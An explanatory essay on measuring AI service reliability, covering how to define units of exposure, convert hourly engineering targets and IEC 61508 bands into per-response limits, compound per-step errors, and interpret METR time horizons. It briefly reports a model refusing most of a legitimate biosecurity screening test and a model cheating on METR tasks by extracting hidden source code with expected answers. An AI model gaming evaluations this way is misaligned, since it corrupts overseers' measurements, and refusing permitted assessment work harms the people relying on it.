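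The difference can be large. The logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, but come from only 19 people, an average of about 250 conversations each. The median conversation had 14 messages. Counting per conversation could record the harm to these 19 people as thousands of failures, or as very few if most of the conversations looked harmless on their own. The 19 people are not a representative sample, so we can't use the logs to estimate how common such histories are. But Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, also found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

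Developers have begun to act on this. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to later ones. In difficult tests spanning several conversations, the company's updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

A per-user figure needs a definition too. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each user's conversations that their classifiers flagged. Suppose one user has 100 conversations, 50 of them flagged, and nine others have 10 each, none flagged. The average share per user is 5%, but 10% of users have at least one flagged conversation and 26% of all conversations are flagged. Any per-user figure also requires the company to link each person's conversations, which reduces their privacy.

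### A billing-dispute claim, field by field

Once the assessor has chosen a unit, they have to define it in the claim. Zhao does this for the billing dispute, using a customer-support model that answers questions and can recommend handing a customer to staff but can't change accounts. The numbers are illustrative.

| Field | Entry in Zhao's example |
|---|---|
| User population | Customers whose questions follow a stated *operational profile*, a list of the kinds of request and how often each occurs |
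| Start | A new billing-dispute request, with the previous conversation cleared from the model's context |
| End | An adequate answer, escalation to staff, abandonment by the customer, or a preset limit on the exchange |
| Severity | Level 3 or higher, such as materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details, or a false report that the dispute is resolved |
| Threshold | Below 2.5% of conversations |
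| Confidence | A one-sided 95% upper bound, which must itself be below the threshold |
| Version | One fixed configuration of the service, with a review date |

A failure rate holds only for the mix of requests it was measured on, so tests on simple questions about due dates don't support a claim about the failure rate for customers who dispute foreign-currency charges. The profile might therefore separate requests by type of dispute, language and the customer's circumstances.

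How a reliability claim counts escalated and abandoned disputes can decide whether the system meets the threshold. Suppose 1,000 disputes produce 900 answers, 18 of them severe failures, along with 60 escalations and 40 abandoned conversations. If escalation and abandonment both count as acceptable, the failure rate is 1.8%. Leaving them out of the total makes it 18 in 900, or 2.0%. Counting every abandoned conversation as a severe failure makes it 5.8%, more than twice the threshold. Zhao requires the claim to state how it treats these outcomes but doesn't prescribe a treatment.

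Escalation is often the right result for a model that can't change accounts, so counting it as a failure could encourage the company to keep customers away from staff. Abandonment is harder to classify, because a customer who leaves may have the answer or may have given up. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so silence is poor evidence of success. The most reasonable approach is to have reviewers read a sample of abandoned conversations and grade them like the rest.

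The severity field prevents an awkward phrase from counting the same as a leaked account number. The threshold limits how often the service may fail, and the confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be. If its assumptions hold, a 95% upper bound falls below the true rate in at most 5% of such assessments. In Zhao's worked decision, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company should not accept the service yet, although the true rate may still be below the 2.5% threshold.

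The version includes the model, system prompt, document retrieval method, filters, permissions and request routing. Zhao records the grading rules and the judge separately because a stricter judge can raise the measured failure rate even when the service hasn't changed.

### Mistakes in drawing task boundaries

Even a careful claim can go wrong when somebody applies it to a log. Most boundary mistakes leave traces in the data:

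- Splitting one problem into several units. A customer who returns an hour later about the same bill starts a second conversation, and the log may mark the first as resolved. The data will show many customers coming back soon after a supposed success.
- Merging several problems into one unit. The failure rate then climbs with the length of the conversation. Phang and colleagues marked a conversation as emotional if any one message was, and warn that this can produce false positives in long conversations. Comparing conversations of similar length helps.
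- Counting one failure several times. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI on everyday digital work, grades each task on several components, 4.3 on average. In its analysis of failures, an output in the wrong format counts as a failure on every component, so one mistake becomes about four. Failures will arrive in blocks that match the number of components.
- Dropping cases that the system didn't finish. The log will contain more starts than graded outcomes. In a screening test that *BioFirewall* (2026) reports, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94 of 200 biological sequences, including 57 of the 100 that stood in for toxins. Its detection rate therefore rests on the other 43, and its rate of false alarms on 63 of the 100 benign sequences.
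- Keeping unclear cases in the total without ever counting them as failures. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) does this with ambiguous replies, which lowers both the rate of complying with harmful prompts and the rate of refusing benign ones. The sign is that the shares of clear successes and clear failures add up to less than 100%.
- Ending the task before its consequences appear. Programmers will later undo changes that the log lists as successful, or the company will pay refunds on disputes that it had closed.
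- Carrying memory from one task into the next. Failures will follow failures more often than the average rate predicts, though a run of similar hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

Zhao considers it an open question whether independent assessors would construct equivalent units from the same written claim. A company can test this on its own service by giving two people the claim and one day's log, then comparing how many conversations and failures each person counts.

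## Translating an engineering target into queries or tasks

The billing-dispute claim's threshold of 2.5% of conversations is not derived from anything. Engineering thresholds are usually stated per hour, such as one failure in a billion flight hours, so a company that wants to use one has to convert it into a limit per response or per conversation. The conversion is a single division. It is harder to decide which hour to use and to check that the AI system fails in the way the division assumes.

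### The procedure

1. Fix whose hour the target refers to. It can be an hour of the whole service, of one conversation, or of the human work that the AI does.
2. Count the demands in that hour. For a chatbot a demand is usually one query that needs a response, and for an agent it is one task.
3. Divide the hourly target by that count. This gives the highest acceptable failure rate per demand.
4. State the assumptions, including when the company counted the demands, what mix of requests they came from and how severe a failure the target covers.

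Engineers already do this division for low-demand functions when they work out the required probability of failure on demand (PFD) from a tolerable accident rate, as Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains.

If the support service has a target of one failure in a billion service hours, the limit per response is about 1.4 failures in a trillion, because the service gives 500,000 responses in 720 service hours, or 694 an hour. Those responses take up 10,000 conversation hours, at 50 an hour, so the limit per conversation hour is about 7 failures in 100 billion. The two hourly limits differ by a factor of 14 because, on average, 14 conversations are running at once.

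| Kind of hour | Responses in the hour | Limit per response | Conversations in the hour | Limit per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service hour | 694 | 1.4 in a trillion | 139 | 7.2 in a trillion |
| Conversation hour | 50 | 2 in 100 billion | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Human-equivalent hour, at 12 minutes a conversation | 25 | 4 in 100 billion | 5 | 2 in 10 billion |

For agents, the choice of hour can matter even more. An agent that does an eight-hour programming job in 20 minutes completes three such tasks per clock hour, so a target of one failure in a billion clock hours allows one failure in three billion tasks. If the target refers to human-equivalent hours, each task counts as eight hours and the limit is eight failures in a billion tasks. Both limits apply only to tasks of about that length.

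The chatbot's actual failure rate, 1 in 10,000 responses, is 5 million times the conversation-hour limit and about 70 million times the service-hour limit. But aviation's one in a billion applies to failures that could destroy an aircraft, and a wrong refund amount is far less severe. If the company instead used the FAA's limit for minor failure conditions, about 1 in 1,000 flight hours, the conversation-hour limit would be 2 in 100,000 responses, and the chatbot's failure rate would be five times that. The severity assumption in step 4 can therefore change the result far more than the choice of hour does.

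Step 2 can use an average count even though traffic varies through the day, because a target like PFH is itself an average frequency over a period. If each response fails with probability *p*, an hour with *n* responses contains *np* failures on average, and averaging over busy and quiet hours gives *p* times the average *n*. Clustered failures don't change that average. The conversion formula in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* multiplies *p* by the probability of each possible number of demands but leaves out the number itself, so as printed it gives the same answer for a busy hour and a quiet one.

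A company that wants to meet the target in every hour has to divide by the busiest hour's count instead. If that count were 2,000 responses, the service-hour limit would fall from 1.4 to 0.5 in a trillion.

### Which hour resembles a flight hour

The FAA adds up the flight hours of all aircraft of a type, so 14 airliners flying for an hour make 14 flight hours, just as 14 hour-long conversations make 14 conversation hours. When a failure stays within one conversation, as a wrong refund amount usually does, the conversation hour is the closer match to the flight hour.

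But an aircraft also carries many people, and a crash harms all of them at once. Some AI failures affect many people too. If somebody writes the wrong refund policy into the chatbot's instructions, every customer who asks about refunds gets a wrong answer until somebody corrects the instructions. For that kind of failure, the whole service is like one aircraft, so the service hour is a better match, and the company should count the faulty instruction as one failure however many wrong answers it causes.

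The service-hour and conversation-hour limits also behave differently as the service grows. With 100 times the traffic, the service-hour limit tightens to 1.4 in 100 trillion responses. At 100 million conversations a day, it would be about 5 in 100 quadrillion, which no test could confirm. The conversation-hour limit stays at 2 in 100 billion, so it allows 100 times as many failures in 100 times as much conversation. The FAA's limit per flight hour also allows more failures as flying increases, because it doesn't tighten when airlines buy more aircraft.

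A conversation-hour target holds each customer's risk steady, while a service-hour target holds the total number of failures steady. For wrong billing advice, controlling each customer's risk seems better, because a customer is no worse off if the company has a million others. The total matters more when the harm falls on outsiders. If a chatbot sometimes helps people commit fraud, the victims' risk grows with the number of frauds, even if additional harmless conversations keep the rate per conversation-hour low.

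Measuring exposure in conversation hours makes the limit per response depend on the customers' pace. If conversations last 12 minutes instead of 6, the limit loosens to 4 in 100 billion responses, although a wrong answer does as much harm as before. To prevent this, the company can calculate the limit per response once and keep it until a stated review date.

### The support service against the SIL bands

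The same month of service can look excellent or very poor under IEC 61508, depending on whether failures are counted per response or per hour. One failure in 10,000 responses falls in the SIL 3 band for failures on demand, which runs from 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000. With 49 failures instead of 50, the service would have been in SIL 4. But it has 0.07 failures per service hour, about 7,000 times the limit for SIL 1, the weakest level, which requires fewer than one failure in 100,000 hours. Per conversation hour, it has 0.005 failures, which is 500 times the limit.

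Translating the hourly limits into responses shows how far the service would have to improve:

| Hourly limit | Limit per response, by service hour | Limit per response, by conversation hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1: 1 in 100,000 hours | 1.4 in 100 million | 2 in 10 million |
| SIL 2: 1 in a million hours | 1.4 in a billion | 2 in 100 million |
| SIL 3: 1 in 10 million hours | 1.4 in 10 billion | 2 in a billion |
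| SIL 4: 1 in 100 million hours | 1.4 in 100 billion | 2 in 10 billion |

Under IEC 61508, the company could not claim the SIL 3 reading. Low-demand mode is limited to one demand a year, according to Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), and the support service answers about 6 million queries a year. Counting by customer also exceeds the limit, because the average customer receives 10 responses a month, or 120 a year. The service is therefore in high-demand mode and has to use the hourly bands.

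The reason, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, is that a failure in a function that acts frequently may lead straight to an accident. With one demand a year, 1 failure in 10,000 demands means one failure in 10,000 years. In the support service, the same failure rate means a wrong answer every 14 hours.

A good hourly rate also wouldn't be enough to earn a SIL. Engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from design flaws, according to the 2025 draft of the standard's third edition (iTeh, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2025). Under the draft, they can claim the target for a safety function if they have met all the standard's other requirements, which cover matters such as hazard analysis, documentation and independent assessment.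 A chatbot's monthly log provides no evidence on any of these. The company can still use the bands as a scale of frequency, but it shouldn't describe its chatbot as "SIL 3".

### Errors that recur on every demand

The hourly bands suit hardware that breaks, because accidents cannot happen more often than hidden faults do. For a function at the SIL 1 limit, the chipmaker Analog Devices puts that maximum at roughly one hazardous event every ten years.

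A language model has no such ceiling, because it can give a wrong answer without anything having broken. Suppose the support chatbot has learned an out-of-date refund rule, and 1 query in 10,000 concerns that rule. At present traffic it gives 50 wrong answers a month, and if traffic doubles it gives 100. The first wrong answer doesn't shut the service down for repair, and the error may go unnoticed if no customer complains. Multiplying the demand rate by the failure rate gives the right number of failures here, although it overstates accidents for a seized valve under frequent demands.

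The failure rate per response therefore depends partly on how customers use the system. For software that always answers a given input the same way, Zhao writes the PFD as the sum of the shares of use of all inputs that cause a dangerous failure. A language model may answer the same query correctly one day and wrongly the next, so the sum has to cover all inputs, with each input's share of use multiplied by its chance of failure.

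Suppose 50,000 of the month's responses concerned bills and contained 45 of the failures, while 450,000 concerned orders and contained 5. If the share of billing queries rises from 10% to 20% and the total number of responses stays the same, the service will have about 94 failures a month instead of 50. It will use nearly twice as much of its hourly failure limit, even though the model hasn't changed.

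Use strongly affects the hourly failure rate, as an older example from Zhao shows. Adams's study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years on average. Zhao uses this finding to argue that removing a hundred such faults would improve reliability less than removing one that appears every five years. If the 5,000 years refer to running time on one installation, then 5,000 installations would together encounter such a fault about once a year. Similarly, the many users of a popular AI service will together find inputs that one user might never try.

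Errors that depend on the input also make it risky to multiply two failure rates, as aircraft manufacturers do for independent faults. Two independent checks that each missed 1 error in 10,000 would together miss only 1 in 100 million. But two copies of the same language model are likely to be wrong about the same refund rule. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, recommends making duplicate systems diverse, for example by using different teams, training data and labelling rules. The company would still need to measure how often the two systems made the same mistake before multiplying their failure rates.

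### Demands on a safety filter

Counting every query as a demand works for a chatbot that has to answer every query, but not for a safety filter that blocks harmful requests before the chatbot answers them. According to a paper from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, the process-industry standard IEC 61511 doesn't formally define a demand. The paper interprets the term as a state or event that requires a response from the safety function. The filter's demands are therefore the harmful requests, not queries it doesn't have to block, such as a question about a late parcel.

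Suppose 50 of the month's 500,000 queries are attempts to obtain another customer's account details, and the filter lets one through. Its failure rate is 1 in 50 demands, or 2%. Dividing the one miss by all the traffic gives 1 in 500,000, which is 10,000 times smaller because only 1 query in 10,000 is such an attempt. As a PFD, 2% would fall in the SIL 1 band, while 1 in 500,000 would be lower than the standard allows anyone to claim.

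The company can set a target for this filter based on the number of leaks it will tolerate. Fifty harmful requests a month add up to 6,000 in ten years, so if the company accepts one leaked account in that time, the filter can miss at most 1 in 6,000 harmful requests. If the number of harmful requests doubles, the limit tightens to 1 in 12,000. This calculation assumes that the number of requests doesn't depend on how the filter responds, which is false when an attacker keeps rewording a blocked request.

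At 600 demands a year, this filter is in high-demand mode. The same filter might also block requests for help in making a weapon, but a small billing service might receive less than one such request a year. For those requests the filter would be in low-demand mode, so PFD would be the appropriate measure. In a general-purpose chatbot with many more users, the filter could be in high-demand mode for both kinds of request. A developer who sells a filter to several companies therefore can't give it a single mode or hourly failure rate, but can report its miss rate for each kind of harmful request.

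The number of demands is hard to observe because the harmful requests that a filter misses look like ordinary traffic in the log. If the filter blocks 49 harmful requests and misses one that nobody notices, the company will count 49 demands and no failures. Reviewers who read 10,000 of the roughly 500,000 queries that got through would have a 2% chance of seeing the missed request. Testing the filter with planted harmful requests gives a better estimate of the miss rate, but it doesn't show how many real ones arrive. The company still needs to review samples of traffic for that, perhaps concentrating on users whom the filter has already blocked.

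Some filters examine the chatbot's answers instead of the users' requests. For these filters, a demand is a harmful answer, so the number of demands depends on the model as well as the users. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a category for AI that isn't part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly, for instance by raising or lowering its demand rate. If the support chatbot refused 45 of the 50 harmful requests, the answer filter would face 5 demands a month and could miss 1 in 600 while meeting the same target. The remaining 5 are probably the most cleverly worded, though, so a miss rate measured on all 50 could be too optimistic.

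### Guidance on functional safety and AI

Published guidance gives the company little help with the conversion. The chapters of ISO/IEC TR 5469 on testing and monitoring contain no formula for turning an hourly target into a limit per response or task. If developers cannot prove a core function correct, the chapters advise them to derive its acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system and justify it. Developers then use that rate and a confidence interval to set the size of the test set. This is the same approach as dividing a system's hourly target among its demands, but the report doesn't specify the unit or the arithmetic.

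In one of the report's examples, a warehouse robot uses a neural network to judge distances from camera images and stops if something is too close. The report suggests measures for assessing the network per pixel, image, image sequence and data set. It also suggests documents that map these measures to existing safety standards, but leaves the developer to choose the unit and do the conversion.

Suppose the robot takes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. A demand occurs when a person steps into the robot's path, and that person appears in many images. Counting each image as a demand would put the SIL 1 limit at about 3 wrong images in 10 billion, but one wrong image may do no harm if the next is right. A run of wrong images could make the robot stop too late, and such runs are likely because consecutive images look alike. The developer therefore needs to count people who enter the robot's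 path and find out how often it fails to stop in time.

The report also suggests including more rare, high-impact events in the test data than occur in normal use. This helps developers find dangerous failures, but it distorts the measured failure rate. If half the support service's test queries were about bills, its measured rate would be about 4.6 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Zhao describes a correction called *importance sampling*, in which assessors test failure-prone cases more often and then weight each result by how common the case is in real use. The company should make this correction before comparing a test result with a translated target.

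ISO/IEC TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes according to whether existing safety methods are enough. Existing safety standards cover Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and the report identifies no methods that reduce the risk enough for Class III. It describes deep learning models as more likely to belong in Class II or III, so a large language model would probably be in one of those. The 2025 draft revision of IEC 61508 applies to Class I software and, together with the new specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. It doesn't cover Class III software, although the hardware that runs such software can still have a SIL. The draft keeps the separate tables for low and high demand and adds no column for queries or tasks. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the finished edition.

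ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the technical report, has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The abstract for the requirements part, on the German standards body DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence*, lists terminology, risk factors, methods and architectures, but not failure-rate targets or units of exposure. The examples part would be a natural place for a worked conversion, but it was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

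Even with a standard formula, the company would have to supply its own demand count and decide whose hours the target covers. It can record both in the reliability claim, alongside the limit per response. For the support service, the company might record a target of one failure in a billion conversation hours, a count of 50 responses per conversation hour, and the month in which it measured that count.

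## Converting rates per token or step into rates per task

A company may want to limit the failure rate per conversation or task but only know the rate per token or step. To convert that rate, it needs to know how many tokens or steps a task takes, whether one failed step makes the whole task fail, and whether failures occur independently or in clusters.

### The compounding formula

If each of a task's *n* steps fails independently with probability *p*, all of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one failed step is enough to make the task fail, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

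When *np* is well below 1, the result is close to *np* itself, because few tasks contain two failures. With 1 failure in 1,000 steps, the two compare as follows:

| Steps in the task | *np* | Probability that the task fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 500% | 99.3% |

*np* is the average number of failed steps per task, so it can exceed 1 and isn't always a valid probability. For long tasks, the company needs the full formula.

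The formula can also convert a limit per task into a limit per step. If *P* is the highest acceptable failure rate per task, the limit per step is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*), or roughly *P*/*n* when *P* is small. A coding agent that takes 50 steps per task and is allowed to fail 1 task in 100 can therefore fail on at most about 1 step in 5,000.

Using the average number of steps can give a misleading failure rate per task when errors are common and tasks vary in length. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of steps, and half its tasks have 10 steps while the other half have 190. The average is 100 steps, for which the formula gives a failure rate of 63%. But the short tasks fail 10% of the time and the long ones 85%, so the real rate is 47%. Applying the formula to each length separately and then averaging the results across tasks avoids this error.

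### Failures that share a conversation

For the support service, the formula predicts about 5 failed conversations in 10,000, or 50 in the month, but reviewers found only 40. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 50 failed responses had been spread at random, the chance of even two falling in the same conversation would have been only about 1%.

Dividing *np* by the average number of failures in a failed conversation gives the exact share of conversations that fail, even when failures cluster. Here that average is 50/40, or 1.25, and 5 in 10,000 divided by 1.25 is 4 in 10,000. Calculating the average requires a count of failed conversations, so the conversion saves no work in the month of the count. It can help in later months if failures keep clustering to the same degree.

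Even without that count, the company knows that the rate per conversation is between *p*, or 1 in 10,000, and *np*, or 5 in 10,000, however the failures are related. It would be at the lower limit if the 50 failures filled all 5 responses in each of 10 conversations. For a given rate per response, clustering therefore means fewer conversations with a failure.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues the opposite, that if errors are positively correlated because a confused agent tends to stay confused, long tasks fail exponentially more often than they would with independent errors. This can't be right for a fixed error rate per step, because the probability of failing the task can't exceed *np*, whatever the correlation. An early mistake can cause later ones, but if the first has already made the task fail, the later ones don't raise the task failure rate.

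Failures also cluster by task when an agent tries the same tasks repeatedly. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail customer-service tasks. It succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task 25% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, that figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and poor at others, so the 61% doesn't describe its chances on a typical task.

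### The argument that long outputs must fail

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the compounding formula in 2023 talks to argue that language models that write one token at a time are bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that the answer stays correct shrinks exponentially with length. At 1 error in 1,000 tokens, a 200-token answer would go wrong 18% of the time and a 5,000-token report more than 99% of the time.

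One reply is that some tokens carry more risk than others. The support service has 1 failure per 2 million tokens, so the formula predicts that answers ten times as long would fail ten times as often. That might be true if the extra text contained nine more refund calculations, but if it contained apologies and a description of the returns page, answers would fail about as often as before. In a sentence about a refund, most of the risk comes from the amount and the date, and most of the other words could vary without harming anyone.

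Agents can also fix their mistakes, but the formula treats every mistake as final. Suppose a coding agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps in a 100-step task. It will make at least one mistake in 63% of tasks. If it runs tests and so finds and fixes 95% of its mistakes, only 1 step in 2,000 leaves a mistake uncorrected, and about 5% of tasks fail. The *p* in the formula should therefore be the rate of mistakes that remain at the end of the task. Assessors can't measure that rate by grading steps one at a time.

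These replies refute the claim that long outputs must fail, but they don't show that the rate per step stays constant over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, telling them at every turn which words to look up, and asking them to keep a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy per step fell during the run, partly because models made more errors once their own earlier errors were in the context. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering greatly reduced it, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

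According to the paper, compounding also means that a small improvement in per-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks an agent can complete. By the formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693.

Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs and 1,048,575 moves. Their system used separate model calls for each move, accepted a move only when it was three votes ahead of any alternative, and finished without an error.

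To see why voting helps so much, suppose each call is wrong 1 time in 500. Single calls would produce about 2,100 wrong moves over the whole puzzle. With voting, if the calls were independent, a wrong move would gain a three-vote lead only about 8 times in a billion, so the chance of any error in the puzzle would be less than 1%. But this depends on errors being independent and on moves being easy for a program to compare. If the support chatbot has learned the wrong refund rule, every vote may go to the same wrong answer.

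Splitting a task into pieces doesn't by itself raise the success rate. Khanal and colleagues estimate that dividing very long tasks into short segments would raise the success rate of one model, DeepSeek V3, from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short tasks. But 92.9% is the chance of completing one segment. If a task had four segments and needed all of them, the chance of completing it would be 0.929⁴, or 74%, which is lower than the original 79.8%. The gain has to come from checking each segment and repeating the ones that fail.

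### Measuring a task by human time

Steps are an awkward measure when one is a trivial file search and the next is a difficult design decision. The research organisation METR instead measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human time, at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

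To estimate a horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then runs the agent several times on each task, records each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve to the results. The curve, called *log-logistic*, gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

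Exposure here is measured in human-equivalent hours, meaning the time a person would need to do the work. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Testers can't create a long task by adding up short ones. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work.

METR times people who come to each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so the same work would count as fewer human-equivalent hours and the agent's failure rate per hour would be higher.

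An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives such an agent the same kind of two-hour job every day could see it succeed nearly every time or fail nearly every time.

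METR can no longer reliably measure the strongest recent models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, added in February 2026, was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

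When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

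### From a constant hazard to a falling one

A 50% horizon is not much use to a company that needs 99% success, unless it knows how success changes with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's *hazard rate* is roughly the same for each minute a human would take to do the task. The hazard rate is the rate of failing at a given point among runs that have not yet failed.

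The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks, a quarter of twenty-hour tasks and an eighth of thirty-hour tasks. This is the compounding formula with minutes of human work in place of steps. This pattern would follow if a task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one failed the whole task.

If the hazard is constant, the horizon for a success rate *q* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *q*/ln 0.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 80% success the multiplier is 0.32. METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The formula fit human results less well. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, so a constant hazard predicted about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success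 rate was still above 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a *Weibull* curve, which allows the hazard to change. The hazard is constant if the curve's shape parameter, *k*, is 1, rises if *k* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. In February Ord accepted, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that these results contradicted his hypothesis of a constant hazard. He was convinced by the values of *k* rather than the better fit, since a curve with an extra parameter nearly always fits better. *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

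With a Weibull curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power (*t*/*h*)^*k*, where *h* is the task length at which success is 50%. The task length for a success rate *q* is then *h* multiplied by (ln *q*/ln 0.5)^(1/*k*). For 99% success, ln 0.99/ln 0.5 is 0.0145. If *h* is ten hours, a constant hazard (*k* = 1) gives a task length of 8.7 minutes. With a *k* of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.00086, and the task length is 31 seconds.

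| Required success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, Weibull with *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The falling hazard makes the agent worse on tasks shorter than ten hours but better on longer ones. On twenty-hour tasks it succeeds 35% of the time instead of 25%.

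Converting with the wrong curve can therefore make the estimated success rate too high or too low. Suppose the Weibull curve is right and a company tests this agent only on one-hour tasks, where it succeeds 84% of the time. If the company assumes a constant hazard, it will predict 0.84¹⁰, or about 17% success, on ten-hour tasks, when the true figure is 50%.

The hazard may fall because an agent that has got through the early part of a task has understood it and is less likely to fail later. The average hazard can also fall when nothing about the agent changes during a task. In his 2025 paper, Ord noted that if some tasks are easier than others per minute of human work, averaging over them gives a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant within each one. Suppose half the tasks have a 20% chance of failure per hour and the other half 2%. The average is 11% in the first hour. After ten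 hours, most runs at the harder tasks have failed, and the average among the surviving runs is about 4%.

METR's results at least partly support the second explanation, since GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others. The data can't separate the two explanations very well, because the fits compare passes and failures on tasks of different lengths and don't use when a run went wrong. A company with logs of its own agent could check when the fatal mistakes occur.

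### How uncertain the 99% horizon is

The Weibull curve is not clearly better than METR's log-logistic one. According to Ord, Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better, but the Weibull 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. If that ratio held for the ten-hour agent, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes under the log-logistic curve instead of 31 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

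The ratio varies between agents. In a March 2026 analysis of its own methods, METR published enough about its fits for Claude Opus 4.6 to extend them to 99% success. The log-logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds and the Weibull about 8 seconds, whereas a constant hazard would give ten minutes for a model with a 12-hour horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, nearly all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

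The same analysis shows that the choice of curve matters a lot even at lower success rates. For recent models, reasonable alternatives to METR's standard curve reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The standard curve is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the easy failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon even though the results were better.

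METR also tried a curve on which agents fail 0.5% of the time on even the easiest tasks. If agents' failure rate does have such a floor, no task is short enough for 99.9% success, and the bottom row of the table would not apply. When METR tested the alternatives on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, the Weibull and most of the log-logistic variants, including the one with a floor, predicted about equally well. A log-logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best.

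Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose steadily elsewhere. If that is right, when a 30-minute job is cut into ten 3-minute jobs, each may be only slightly more likely to succeed than the original, so the chance of completing all ten could be much lower than the chance of completing the original job.

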